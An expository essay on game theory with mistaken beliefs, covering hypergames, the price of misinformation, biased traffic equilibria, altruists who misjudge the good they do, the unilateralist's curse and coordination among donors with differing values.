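In the first case, an informed altruist with a weight of 1/3 would choose an effort of 8/11 and receive 0.446, the same effort and payoff as the mistaken egoist. But the egoist cares only about her own payoff, and she would earn about 0.003 more by cutting her effort to 0.67 if her partner's stayed the same. The altruist could not raise her utility of 0.601 by changing her effort.

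This makes it hard to say whether someone should correct the egoist's mistake. If both partners learn that she now knows the true k, both go back to 2/3. Her payoff falls from 0.446 to 0.444, and his from 0.465 to 0.444, although she judges her own interests better. The question doesn't arise for the altruist, who has no mistake to correct.

The mistaken egoist also differs from the altruist in always wanting her partner to work harder. The altruist takes into account the burden his effort places on him, so if her own effort is 8/11, she wouldn't want his to exceed about 1.23. Under the second concept, an altruist with a weight of 1/3 would choose an effort of 3/4 only if she thought her partner shared her weight, which would be an error about his motives.

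*Playing the Wrong Game* (Meir and Parkes, 2016) gives two reasons to judge outcomes by objective payoffs, even though one could argue that perceived payoffs matter because people act on them. A planner may care about a particular quantity, such as total travel time, whatever the drivers care about. Or the drivers may care about that quantity too but misjudge it. The second reason doesn't apply to altruists, because their choices reflect what they value. For them, the reason to use objective payoffs is to avoid counting the same payoff twice.

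### Each player in her own game

The second concept comes from hypergame theory, which Peter Bennett proposed in 1977. A hypergame is a list of perceived games, one for each player. These games may differ in who the players are, what they can do or what they want. In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that the others see a different game. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player does, and has a view about what the others see. *Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) reviews 44 studies that use the idea, in fields such as cybersecurity and robotics.

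In *Preservation of Misperceptions*, Sasaki and Kijima give an example based on the Battle of the Sexes. A boy prefers boxing and a girl prefers a concert. He wrongly believes that she has no interest in boxing, and she wrongly believes that he has no interest in music. In the game he perceives, she will certainly go to the concert, so he goes there. In the game she perceives, he will certainly go to the boxing, so she goes there, and both spend the evening alone.

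Both players know their own payoffs in this example. Selfish players need each other's payoffs only to predict each other's actions, so errors about those payoffs can cause this kind of harm under the second concept but not under the first.

A perceived game can also leave out an action. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) reconstructs Bennett and Malcolm Dando's 1979 analysis of the fall of France in 1940. The French command considered only two German options, an attack on the Maginot Line and an attack in the north. The northern attack was better for Germany whatever France did, so France reinforced the north. Germany attacked through the Ardennes, which the French had ruled out because of the terrain. If both sides had seen all the options, the only pure equilibrium would have been a German attack in the north, with French forces ready to counter-attack in the Ardennes. Trencsenyi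 used a program to search for beliefs that would make sense of what happened, and found that the German command must have expected France to reinforce the north.

*A Study of Misinformation Games* (Varsos, Flouris and colleagues, 2021) defined a closely related model that includes both the objective game and the games the players perceive. Players in a misinformation game don't know that they may be wrong, whereas players in a Bayesian game, the standard model of uncertainty, know what they are unsure about and allow for it.

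When players perceive different games, knowing more than the others isn't always an advantage. *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* (Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo, 2025) studies a game in which each player pays a fee to bet on an event with two possible outcomes, and the correct bettors share the pot. Most players see only public data and don't realise that anyone has more. When two well-informed players compete fiercely, the uninformed players can profit on average while the best-informed player loses money.

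Researchers use different names for the same concept, and some also define a stricter one, in which the outcome has to be an equilibrium of every player's perceived game:

| Source | Each plays her part of an equilibrium of her own perceived game | The outcome is an equilibrium of every perceived game |
|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and Kijima | Hyper Nash equilibrium | Stable hyper Nash equilibrium |
| Trencsenyi | Weak hypergame Nash equilibrium | Strong hypergame Nash equilibrium |
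| Trencsenyi and colleagues | – | Hypergame Nash equilibrium |
| Varsos and colleagues | Natural misinformed equilibrium | – |
| Casaburi and colleagues | Subjective Nash equilibria | – |

Under the stricter concept, nobody's action surprises anyone. Sasaki and Kijima prove that if all players know their own payoffs and the available actions, any outcome that satisfies this concept is also an equilibrium of the objective game, because each player is choosing her best reply by her true payoffs. So if players are wrong only about other people's payoffs, any outcome that isn't an equilibrium of the objective game must surprise someone. Players who are wrong about their own payoffs can reach such an outcome without surprise. For example, two partners may both believe that k is 2/3 and both choose 3/4, as each expected the other to do.

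Trencsenyi applies the stricter concept to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, and asks in which perceived games mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. He allows four attitudes (selfish, altruistic, hostile and cooperative), each with its own ranking of the outcomes. A player may have one attitude and expect the other player to have a different one. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in four of the perceived games, those where each player's attitude is either altruistic or cooperative. Since each player may perceive any of these four, there are 16 pairs of perceived games in which both players cooperate and neither is surprised.

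This treats a difference in values as a difference in perception, so the two are as hard to tell apart as in the joint-effort game. But the attitudes don't correspond to moderate altruism weights. His altruist likes being exploited best and exploiting the other player least, which in this dilemma requires an α above 4. His cooperator ranks mutual cooperation first, then exploiting, then mutual defection, then being exploited. No weight gives that ranking, because a player needs an α above 2/3 to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting and an α below 1/4 to prefer mutual defection to being exploited. If both players are cooperators in this sense, they face a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

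### The price of misinformation

*Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues, 2024) defines the price of misinformation as the highest possible W divided by W at the worst outcome the second concept allows, both measured by objective payoffs. Misinformation makes the worst case worse if this ratio is higher than the ordinary price of anarchy, and better if it is lower.

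In their example of harm, the objective game is Chicken. Both players get 6 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator 2. Row believes that she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so she defects. Column believes that he is in a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and he randomises evenly between his two actions. W then averages 5.5, compared with 8 at the worst equilibrium of the objective game and 12 at the optimum. The price of anarchy is 1.5, and the price of misinformation is about 2.2. (Varsos and colleagues report 18/13 and 8/3, but their payoffs imply these figures.)

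Misperceiving the payoffs can also help the players. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 expect every defector to pay a fine of 3 that doesn't exist. Cooperating then looks better whatever the other player does, so both cooperate and get 3 each. The price of misinformation is 1, while the price of anarchy is 3.

In *Coordination Mechanisms with Misinformation*, Varsos, Fasoulakis and colleagues (2022) suggest using such errors deliberately. For parallel roads with linear delays, they propose a way to misinform drivers about the delays so that the drivers choose the socially optimal routes. In Pigou's example, it would be enough to tell drivers that the narrow road takes twice as long as it really does, because selfish drivers would then make the same choices as full altruists.

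Varsos and colleagues point out that a designer who can tell players anything can bring about any behaviour, which makes the problem of designing good rules trivial. But this works only while the players believe what they are told. A driver who takes the narrow road once may find it twice as fast as promised and stop believing the designer.

The measure also has a flaw when a game has several equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes, suppose both people know all the payoffs and each plays their part of the equilibrium they prefer. They miss each other and W is 0. The definition allows this outcome because each action belongs to some equilibrium of the game that the player perceives. The price of misinformation is therefore infinite even though nobody is misinformed, while the price of anarchy is 9/4. In such games, the ratio partly measures failed coordination.

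Many errors have no effect, because an error matters only if it changes a player's choice. Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki (2023), in *Noisy Games*, assume that random noise distorts each payoff before the players see it, and derive the probability that the players still behave much as they would without it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, suppose the noise in each payoff is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A player then has about a 70 per cent chance of still seeing defection as her best action whatever the other player does.

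### Limits on the damage from biased drivers

Meir and Parkes apply the first concept to traffic in which each driver is a tiny part of the total. Drivers settle into an equilibrium of the perceived game, and the biased price of anarchy is the total objective cost of the worst such equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For the joint-effort game, the corresponding ratio of payoffs is 1.125 if neither player makes an error. It falls to 1.07 if both believe k is 2/3 and to 1 if both believe it is 1, then rises without limit as the believed value approaches 1.5.

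One of their examples is a network with two ordinary routes between two towns. Each route has a road that always takes an hour and a road that takes x² hours when a share x of the drivers use it. A shortcut that takes no time lets drivers combine the two x² roads and avoid the two one-hour roads. Selfish drivers all use the shortcut and travel for two hours, which is 1.63 times the best possible average. If the drivers are instead pessimists who plan for three times the expected traffic, an x² road looks to them like a 9x² road, so they avoid the shortcut and split evenly between the ordinary routes. The average trip then takes 1.25 hours, which is 1.02 times the best possible average.

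Pessimism can also do unlimited harm. Suppose the narrow road in Pigou's example takes only x/10 hours, but drivers plan for 20 times the actual traffic, so they think it takes 2x hours. Half of them choose the wide road, which takes an hour, and the average trip is 5.25 times as long as it would be if everybody took the narrow road. This ratio grows as the narrow road gets faster and the drivers get more pessimistic.

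To limit the damage in a whole class of networks, Meir and Parkes extend the smoothness method. Let d(x) be a road's true delay with traffic x, and p(x) the delay that drivers perceive. The road is biased-smooth if there are two numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that for any two amounts of traffic x and z,

x·d(x) + (z − x)·p(x) ≤ λz·d(z) + μx·d(x).

Let x be the traffic on a road at the equilibrium of the perceived game, and z the traffic on it at the social optimum. Since no driver sees a quicker route at the equilibrium, the sum of (z − x)·p(x) over all roads can't be negative. Adding this sum to the equilibrium's true total cost therefore can't lower it, and by the inequality above, the result is at most λ times the optimal cost plus μ times the equilibrium cost. So if all drivers share the same bias, the biased price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). With no bias, p(x) equals d(x),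 and the condition becomes ordinary smoothness.

Altruism is one bias among several here, because an altruistic driver chooses as if each road took longer than it does. For linear delays, the limits are:

| Bias shared by all drivers | Delay they act on | Limit on the biased price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| None | d(x) | 4/3 |
| Altruism, α up to 1 | d(x) + αx·d′(x) | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) |
| Altruism, α of 1 or more | d(x) + αx·d′(x) | (1 + α)²/(4α) |
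| Pessimism, planning for m times the traffic, m from 1 to 2 | d(mx) | 4/(4m − m²) |
| Pessimism, m of 2 or more | d(mx) | m²/(4m − 4) |
| Errors of up to a factor of 1 + δ either way | between d(x)/(1 + δ) and (1 + δ)·d(x) | (4/3)(1 + δ)² |

The limits for altruism and pessimism are the same if m = 1 + α. On a road with travel time ax + b, an altruist with weight α and a pessimist who plans for 1 + α times the traffic both act as if the travel time were a(1 + α)x + b. The same equivalence holds in the joint-effort game, with the same factor. The equivalence takes a different form when delays aren't linear. On an x² road, an altruist acts on (1 + 2α)x², so an altruist would need a weight of 4 to behave like the pessimists who avoided the shortcut.

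These limits assume that all drivers have the same bias. If their biases differ, the harm that some drivers can do to others depends on the shape of the network, which Meir and Parkes measure by its serial-parallel width. A cut is a set of roads whose closure would separate the two towns, and it is minimal if reopening any one of them would reconnect the towns. The width is the largest number of roads from one minimal cut that a single route can include. It is 1 for series-parallel networks and 2 for the network with the shortcut, where one trip can use both x² roads.

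If the width is k, a driver's perceived cost is never higher than it would be if everyone shared her bias and there were k times as much traffic. This holds whatever biases the others have, even if they are trying to cause delays. The proof is by contradiction. If her cost were higher, every route used in the comparison case would contain a road that is busier in the actual equilibrium. These busier roads would include a minimal cut, whose roads together would carry more than k times as many crossings as there are drivers. Some driver would then have to cross more than k roads of the cut in one trip, which is impossible when the width is k.

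A driver in a series-parallel network therefore does at least as well when other drivers' biases differ from hers as when they match. Selfish drivers' perceived costs equal their objective costs, so they do at least as well among altruists as among other selfish drivers. As Brown showed, a partly altruistic population can still increase total congestion in such networks, but any extra delay must fall on the altruists.

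For drivers who all make the same journey on roads with linear delays, Meir and Parkes also bound the biased price of anarchy by the product of a constant, the network's width, and an average over the drivers' biases. A few badly biased drivers therefore do limited damage. The constant is so large that the bound doesn't predict much. For unbiased drivers in a series-parallel network, the bound is about 7, while the true limit is 4/3. A second bound doesn't depend on the network's shape, but it uses the worst bias in the population instead of the average.

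### Predictions that fail

Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, ask how far a player's result falls short of what she predicted. Each player in their model knows her own cost function and plans by solving her own version of the game, as in the second concept. The game-to-real gap is the cost she incurs minus the cost she expected.

They study network games in which the cost of a player's action rises with its square, and its benefit depends on outside conditions and on the actions of the players she is linked to. The joint-effort game is a case with two players, apart from a change of scale. There the gap, measured in payoffs, is

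k × (her effort) × (the effort she expected from her partner − his actual effort).

Suppose she knows that k is 1/2 for her but thinks that it is 2/3 for him. She chooses 15/22, expects him to choose 8/11 and expects to earn 0.465. He chooses 2/3, and she earns 0.444, which leaves a gap of about 0.02 between what she expected and what she earned. If she had known that he would choose 2/3, she could have earned only 0.0002 more, so her own wrong choice accounts for only about 1 per cent of the gap. The rest arises because he chose less than she expected. A large gap therefore shows that a player's forecast was poor, but not that better information would have helped her much.

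Ferguson and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small differences between players' models can produce arbitrarily large gaps, whether the models differ about outside conditions or about the links between players. The joint-effort game shows this when k is close to 2. If k is 1.99 and both players know it, each chooses 100 and earns 10,000. If one player knows this but her partner thinks k is 1.98, he chooses only 50, and she earns 50 instead of the 10,000 she expected. An increase in one player's effort raises the other's by almost as much, so a small difference between their models builds up as each reasons about the other's reply.

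They also derive exact formulas for the gap that show which errors matter most. A common measure of a player's influence, Bonacich centrality, counts the direct and indirect links through which a change at one player spreads to the rest. In an example with ten players, player 5 has the highest centrality, at 5, and player 3 has 3.75. But if player 4 is wrong about the outside conditions facing player 5, her gap is 3.11, while the same error about player 3 gives a gap of 3.78. An error about the most central player doesn't always produce the largest gap, because the gap also depends on how much the two players' influence on the network overlaps.

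Gaps can also be negative, meaning that a player does better than she predicted. In simulations of random networks, the range of outcomes widened in both directions as the players' models differed more. As the differences grew, the typical player did slightly better than she had predicted if the models differed only in the strength of the links, and slightly worse if they also differed in outside conditions.

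## Altruists who are wrong about what benefits others

An altruist's utility includes other people's payoffs, so she can choose badly by misjudging what benefits them, even if she predicts their actions correctly. Such mistakes can leave a group of altruists worse off than a group of egoists would be.

### Favours that cost more than they give

Suppose two players each decide whether to do the other a favour, which lowers the giver's private payoff by 2. Both believe that a favour is worth 6 to the recipient, but it is really worth only 1. If both have an altruism weight of 1/2, each thinks that helping changes her utility by −2 + 6/2 = 1. Both therefore help, and each ends up with a private payoff of −2 + 1 = −1. Two selfish players would not help, and each would end up with 0.

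The altruists believe they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 4, P = 0, T = 6 and S = −2, where any weight above 1/3 leads to cooperation. In the objective game, each favour lowers total welfare W by 1, so even full altruists would refuse to do favours if they knew the true payoffs. While the players hold the false belief, W is 0 when their weights are below 1/3 and −2 when they are above it.

Each player thinks helping is best whatever the other does, so this loss doesn't depend on wrong predictions about the other's behaviour. The mistake can also last, because a helper experiences what she gives up to do a favour but not how much it benefits the other player.

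Underestimating the benefit does less damage than overestimating it. If a favour is worth 6 but the players believe it is worth 1, they don't help. Each then gets 0, the same as egoists, while informed altruists get 4. In this game, altruists do worse than egoists only if they overestimate the good they do.

### Caring about another person's happiness

The altruists so far care about the other player's private payoff. They might instead care about how happy he is overall, which may depend partly on how happy they are. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when such interlocking utilities lead to definite preferences over outcomes. With two people, the simplest version is

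U₁ = u₁ + b₁U₂ and U₂ = u₂ + b₂U₁,

where u₁ and u₂ are private payoffs, and b₁ and b₂ measure how much each person cares about the other's happiness. Putting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = u₁ + b₁u₂ + b₁b₂U₁, and therefore

U₁ = (u₁ + b₁u₂)/(1 − b₁b₂).

The formula holds only if b₁b₂ is below 1, because otherwise each person's happiness would keep raising the other's without limit. The denominator is the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect player 1's choices, and she acts like an ordinary altruist with α = b₁.

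*Different Types of Misperception regarding Benevolence* (Kawabe and Kobayashi, 2010) uses this model to compare two mistakes. If player 1 is wrong about b₂, how much player 2 cares about her, only the denominator changes, and she still ranks the outcomes the same way. If she is wrong about u₂, the numerator changes, and she may prefer a different action. Either mistake makes her wrong about what player 2 wants, so she may mispredict what he will do.

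Kawabe and Kobayashi say that every mistake about the shape of u₂ changes player 1's preferences, but there are exceptions. If b₁ is 1/2 and she mistakes u₂ for 2u₁ + 2u₂, the numerator becomes 2u₁ + u₂, which is twice its true value, so her preferences don't change. They also don't count it as a mistake if she gets only the scale of player 2's payoffs wrong, although this can change her choices too. If she thinks everything matters six times as much to him as it does, she acts on u₁ + 6b₁u₂, as if she cared about him six times as much.

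They suggest that many applications can ignore the other person's benevolence. This works for player 1's own preferences, but only when there are two people. Suppose Ann gives a weight of 0.2 to the happiness of each of two friends, who don't care about her. If the friends don't care about each other, she puts a weight of 0.2 on each one's private payoff. If each friend gives a weight of 0.5 to the other's happiness, anything that benefits one also pleases the other, and Ann puts a weight of 0.4 on each private payoff. If she misjudges how much her friends care about each other, she may do too much or too little for them.

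*Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) proves that when people affect one another only through their well-being, their equilibrium is Pareto optimal under certain conditions. This means that no change could make one person happier without making another less happy. But the result doesn't cover people who misjudge one another's well-being, because it assumes that they respond to how well off others actually are.

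### Trusting a swindler

To illustrate the two mistakes, Kawabe and Kobayashi describe a good-natured man, with a benevolence of 1/2, who meets a nearly selfish swindler, with a benevolence of 0.01. Their private payoffs are as follows, with the man's first:

| | Swindler tricks | Swindler is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Man trusts** | 1, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **Man doesn't trust** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |

The man may overestimate the swindler's benevolence, taking it to be 1/2. Or he may be wrong about the swindler's private payoffs, believing that they are 1 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row. The formula gives the man these utilities:

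| Outcome | Correct beliefs | Wrong about benevolence | Wrong about private payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts, swindler tricks | 3.02 | 4.00 | 1.51 |
| Trusts, swindler is honest | 5.53 | 7.33 | 5.53 |
| Doesn't trust, swindler tricks | 4.02 | 5.33 | 4.02 |
| Doesn't trust, swindler is honest | 2.51 | 3.33 | 4.02 |

The mistake about benevolence multiplies all the correct numbers by about 1.33, so his preferences stay the same. The mistake about private payoffs does change them. Kawabe and Kobayashi say that it also changes his best reply to the swindler's action, but with their numbers his best reply is the same whichever beliefs he holds. He prefers to trust an honest man and not to trust a man who will trick him.

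Being wrong about the private payoffs lowers the risk the man will accept. With correct beliefs, he trusts the swindler if the chance of a trick is at most 3/4, but with mistaken beliefs, he does so only if it is at most 3/8. Trust benefits the swindler by 2, whether or not he tricks the man, but the mistaken man thinks it harms the swindler by 1. A selfish man would accept a chance of up to 1/2, whatever he believed about the swindler's payoffs.

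The altruist's mistake about private payoffs also leads him to expect honesty, because he thinks the swindler gains by being honest. So he trusts, the swindler tricks him, and he gets 1. If he had known the true payoffs, he would have expected a trick and got 3 by not trusting. This loss comes from a bad prediction, and a selfish man with the same false belief would suffer it too.

### Counting benefits but not costs

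Altruists can also go wrong by counting only part of what happens to other people. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) gives an example in which Alice and Bob can rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month, with a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other person to have theirs. These amounts add up to $300, so the apartment seems worth the extra rent.

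But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Each loses $25 and, giving the other's loss a weight of 1/2, is $37.50 worse off by their own altruistic standards. The $50 Alice would pay for Bob's lounge reflects his pleasure in it but leaves out his share of the rent. With an equal split, both gain only if the extra rent is below $200, the sum of what they would pay for their own rooms.

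The same mistake could distort decisions about public spending. Bergstrom describes a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. If they forgot that everyone else would have to pay too, adding up their answers would overstate the value of reducing the hazard.

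Bergstrom suggests asking people only what a project is worth to them personally. If these amounts add up to more than the cost, there is some way to share the cost that leaves everyone better off. He proves this for altruists who accept each person's own view of what is good for that person. A project that fails this test may still benefit everyone, because some people may be willing to pay more than it is worth to them personally for the sake of others.

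### How much weight an unreliable estimate deserves

If people tend to overestimate how much they help others, full altruism may not be the best weight. Suppose a player can take an action that lowers her own payoff by c, and she estimates that it will give others a total benefit of e. She takes it if αe is at least c. Suppose also that the true benefit is, on average, r times her estimate.

Taking the action then changes W by re − c on average, so it raises W when c is less than re. She takes exactly these actions if α = r. If α is higher, she also takes actions with c between re and αe, which lower W on average. If α is lower, she misses actions with c between αe and re, which would have raised W on average. The weight that maximises welfare is therefore r, not 1. In the game with favours, r is 1/6, and a player with this weight would do a favour only if c is at most 1, the favour's actual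 value.

How much the wrong weight matters depends on the costs she faces. Suppose she estimates every benefit at 1, and the cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then, for weights α up to 1, W changes by an average of α(r − α/2) per opportunity.

| True benefit as a share of the estimate (r) | Average change in W at the best weight (α = r) | Average change in W at full altruism (α = 1) |
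|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.25 |

An egoist never helps and so leaves W unchanged. In this example, an altruist does more harm than good if her weight is more than twice r.

The calculation assumes that the player knows her own costs, that r is the same for large and small estimates and doesn't vary with the cost, and that her weight doesn't affect what others do. The last assumption often fails, because people may treat her differently if they know how much she cares about them. And if r is 1 when she helps her family but 1/4 when she helps strangers, no single weight is right for both groups.

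A lower weight is only a substitute for better estimates. If the player knows r, she can instead multiply each estimate by r, and the best weight is then 1 again. If she also lowers the weight to r, she helps only when r²e is at least c, which is too rarely. Correcting the estimates also lets her use one value of r for family and another for strangers.

An altruist may need to discount her estimates even if she is as likely to guess too low as too high. Suppose the true benefits of a range of projects and her errors in estimating them are both normally distributed around zero, with the same spread. She will tend to have overrated the projects she rates highly, and those she rates at e will have an average true benefit of only e/2.

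Choosing the best of several options has a similar effect. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the optimizer's curse, in which people who choose the option with the highest of several noisy estimates should expect to be disappointed. Suppose two charities each do 4 units of good, and a donor is equally likely to rate each of them, independently, at 2 or at 6. If she gives to the one she rates higher, she expects 5 units on average but gets 4.

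### When any one of several altruists can act

Errors become more dangerous when several people could each take the same action. Suppose five scientists have made a discovery that would do more harm than good if published. All care only about the common good, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. If they judge independently and act on their own conclusions, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With twenty scientists, it is 88 per cent.

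*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the name "unilateralist's curse" to a problem that arises when several altruists can each act alone: the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one will take a harmful action by mistake. This can happen even if nobody is biased. In the paper's model, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. If the true value is −1, the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and people act when their estimates are positive, one person alone acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time, but at least one of five does so 58 per cent of the time. Whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise further above the true value as the group grows,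 even though the average estimate becomes more accurate.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent case, in which one team of researchers synthesised the horsepox virus and published its genome, although others might have held back for fear of helping someone make a biological weapon.

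When any one person can block a project, the curse causes good projects to be blocked rather than bad ones to go ahead. If a good project needs the consent of five people, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, at least one of them will block it 41 per cent of the time.

Reducing the scientists' altruism weights wouldn't help. They lose nothing by publishing, so they make the same choice at any positive weight. Multiplying their estimates by a fixed r doesn't help either, because a positive estimate stays positive. Each scientist needs a correction that accounts for how many others could have acted.

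### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should act alone less often, so that the group no longer acts too much. They suggest three ways to follow it.

The simplest remedy is for altruists to share information and talk. This isn't always practical, since they may not know who else could act, and the information itself may be dangerous to share. They may also still disagree afterwards.

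Alternatively, each person can ask what she should believe if she turned out to be the only one in favour. Careful bidders at auctions use similar reasoning when they bid less than their own estimate of an item's worth, because the highest bidder has often overestimated it. Suppose the values of possible projects and people's errors in estimating them are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is positive. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

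The third way is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, imagine how a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five scientists decide, reduces the chance of a harmful publication from 41 to 10 per cent. A majority vote reduces it to 0.9 per cent, because at least three of the five have to make the same mistake. American microbiologists took a similar approach in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. A conference at Asilomar the following year produced guidelines.

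Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. If only those able to act take part, the vote may favour action, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. Those able to act may also be a tiny minority of the people the project would affect.

### Would rational altruists need these rules?

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that people who act only on their own impression are not in equilibrium. Suppose several people can each publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each gets a private signal about which it is. If everyone follows their signal, the choice of a person with a favourable signal matters only if nobody else publishes, which means all the others had unfavourable signals. With three or more people and equally reliable signals, she should therefore not publish.

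But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent, the others' silence reveals nothing about their signals, so she should trust her own and publish. In the symmetric equilibrium, people with favourable signals therefore randomise. With 15 people whose signals are right 75 per cent of the time, each publishes with a probability of about 15 per cent after a favourable signal. The resulting error rates are:

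| How the 15 people decide | Chance that they publish a harmful paper | Chance that they don't publish a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own signal | 99% | Almost 0 |
| Each randomises, as in equilibrium | 43% | 18% |
| They vote, and the majority decides | 2% | 2% |

So rational altruists avoid the worst of the curse, but they still make far more mistakes than a group that votes.

Evidence from auctions suggests that people don't always correct for their optimism. *Decision System Engineering* cites a review of this evidence. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. In other results, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money. But *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*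 cites a study of federal auctions by Hendricks and co-authors, who found that firms bid very rationally. Bidders lose their own money when they overpay, and frequent bidders have many chances to learn. An altruist whose mistakes harm other people may lack both that incentive and those chances to learn.

### Has acting alone been bad in practice?

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own principle. Much progress has come from people who acted against the views of their contemporaries. In 1971, for example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection its main argument, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede much of it.

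Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a wider electorate might have sided with Ellsberg. They also suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential to authority for other reasons, in which case the curse would have brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. This last reply makes the principle depend on circumstances, because adding pressure to conform could make things worse where that pressure is already strong.

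Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that institutions already limit much of the harm. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Similarly, even if most people are right that an entrepreneur's idea will fail, society benefits when many entrepreneurs try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. He gives leaded petrol as an example, because governments in the 1920s had little ability to control pollution.

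### Altruists who disagree about values

The scientists in the curse all want the same thing but disagree about facts. Altruists can also disagree about values, and then they may work against one another even if nobody is mistaken.

Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. The first thinks $1,000 does 15 units of good if it goes to AI safety research, 10 if it goes to preventing climate change, and none if it goes to nature conservation. The second also rates climate change at 10, but rates conservation at 15 and AI safety at zero. If each funds her favourite cause, each gets 15 units of good by her own estimate. If both fund climate work, each gets 20, or 33 per cent more. If a third donor with her own favourite cause also rates climate change at 10, and all three fund climate work, each gets 30 units instead of 15, a gain of 100 per cent.

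But each donor does best by her own values if she funds her favourite cause while the other funds climate work, because she then sees 25 units. If she alone funds climate work, she sees only 10. The donors are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 20, P = 15, T = 25 and S = 10, although neither wants anything for herself. Both thresholds from the earlier analysis are 1/2 in this case, so the donors would cooperate if each gave the other's values at least half as much weight as her own.

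Donors have even more to gain from cooperation when they oppose each other's causes. If one funds a campaign for a law and the other funds a campaign against it, their money may achieve nothing, and both would prefer to spend it on something they agree about.

Donors can have different values without causing this problem. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) studies donors who each judge the distribution of money by whichever of their causes is most underfunded relative to its value. Their equilibrium is unique and Pareto efficient. If the two donors had such preferences and valued the causes in the same proportions, each would give $750 to her favourite cause and $250 to climate work. Neither would neglect climate work, because extra money for her favourite is worth nothing to her while climate work is more underfunded.

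The best response to a disagreement depends on whether it is about facts or values. Suppose instead that the two donors both want to save as many lives as possible, and that each $1,000 donation to a well-tested programme saves 10 lives. Each donor has a favourite programme that she thinks would save 15 lives per donation, and thinks the other's favourite would save none. One of them is right, so if each funds her own favourite, they save 15 lives in total. If both fund the well-tested programme, they save 20. If they first find out who is right and both fund her favourite, they save 30.

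When the donors disagree about values, more evidence about what each programme achieves won't settle which of them has the better standard. If both fund AI safety research, for example, one donor counts 30 units of good and the other counts none. They can still gain by compromising. A majority vote among people with the same aim combines their evidence and is likely to find the right answer, but when their aims differ, it mostly shows which aim has more supporters.

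It can be hard to tell whether people disagree about values or about facts. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions can't keep disagreeing about a fact. Real people often do, so a lasting disagreement doesn't prove that their values differ. Bostrom and colleagues note the same difficulty with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Some vetoes probably reflect national interests and others may reflect different estimates of the common good, but governments tend to defend both kinds by appealing to the common good.

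## Players who are wrong about how altruistic others are

Row may know exactly what benefits Column and still misjudge how much he cares about her. Column's weight isn't part of Row's utility, so she needs to know it only to predict what he will do. If two possible partners have different weights but are equally likely to cooperate, she faces the same decision with either.

This depends on Row's own weight being fixed. If she cared more about people who care about her, Column's weight would matter to her directly.

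### How trust changes the weight a player needs

Suppose Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability q. If he does, cooperating costs her T − R and gives him R − S. If he defects, cooperating costs her P − S and gives him T − P. She cooperates when α times the average benefit to him is at least her average cost, which means

α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)].

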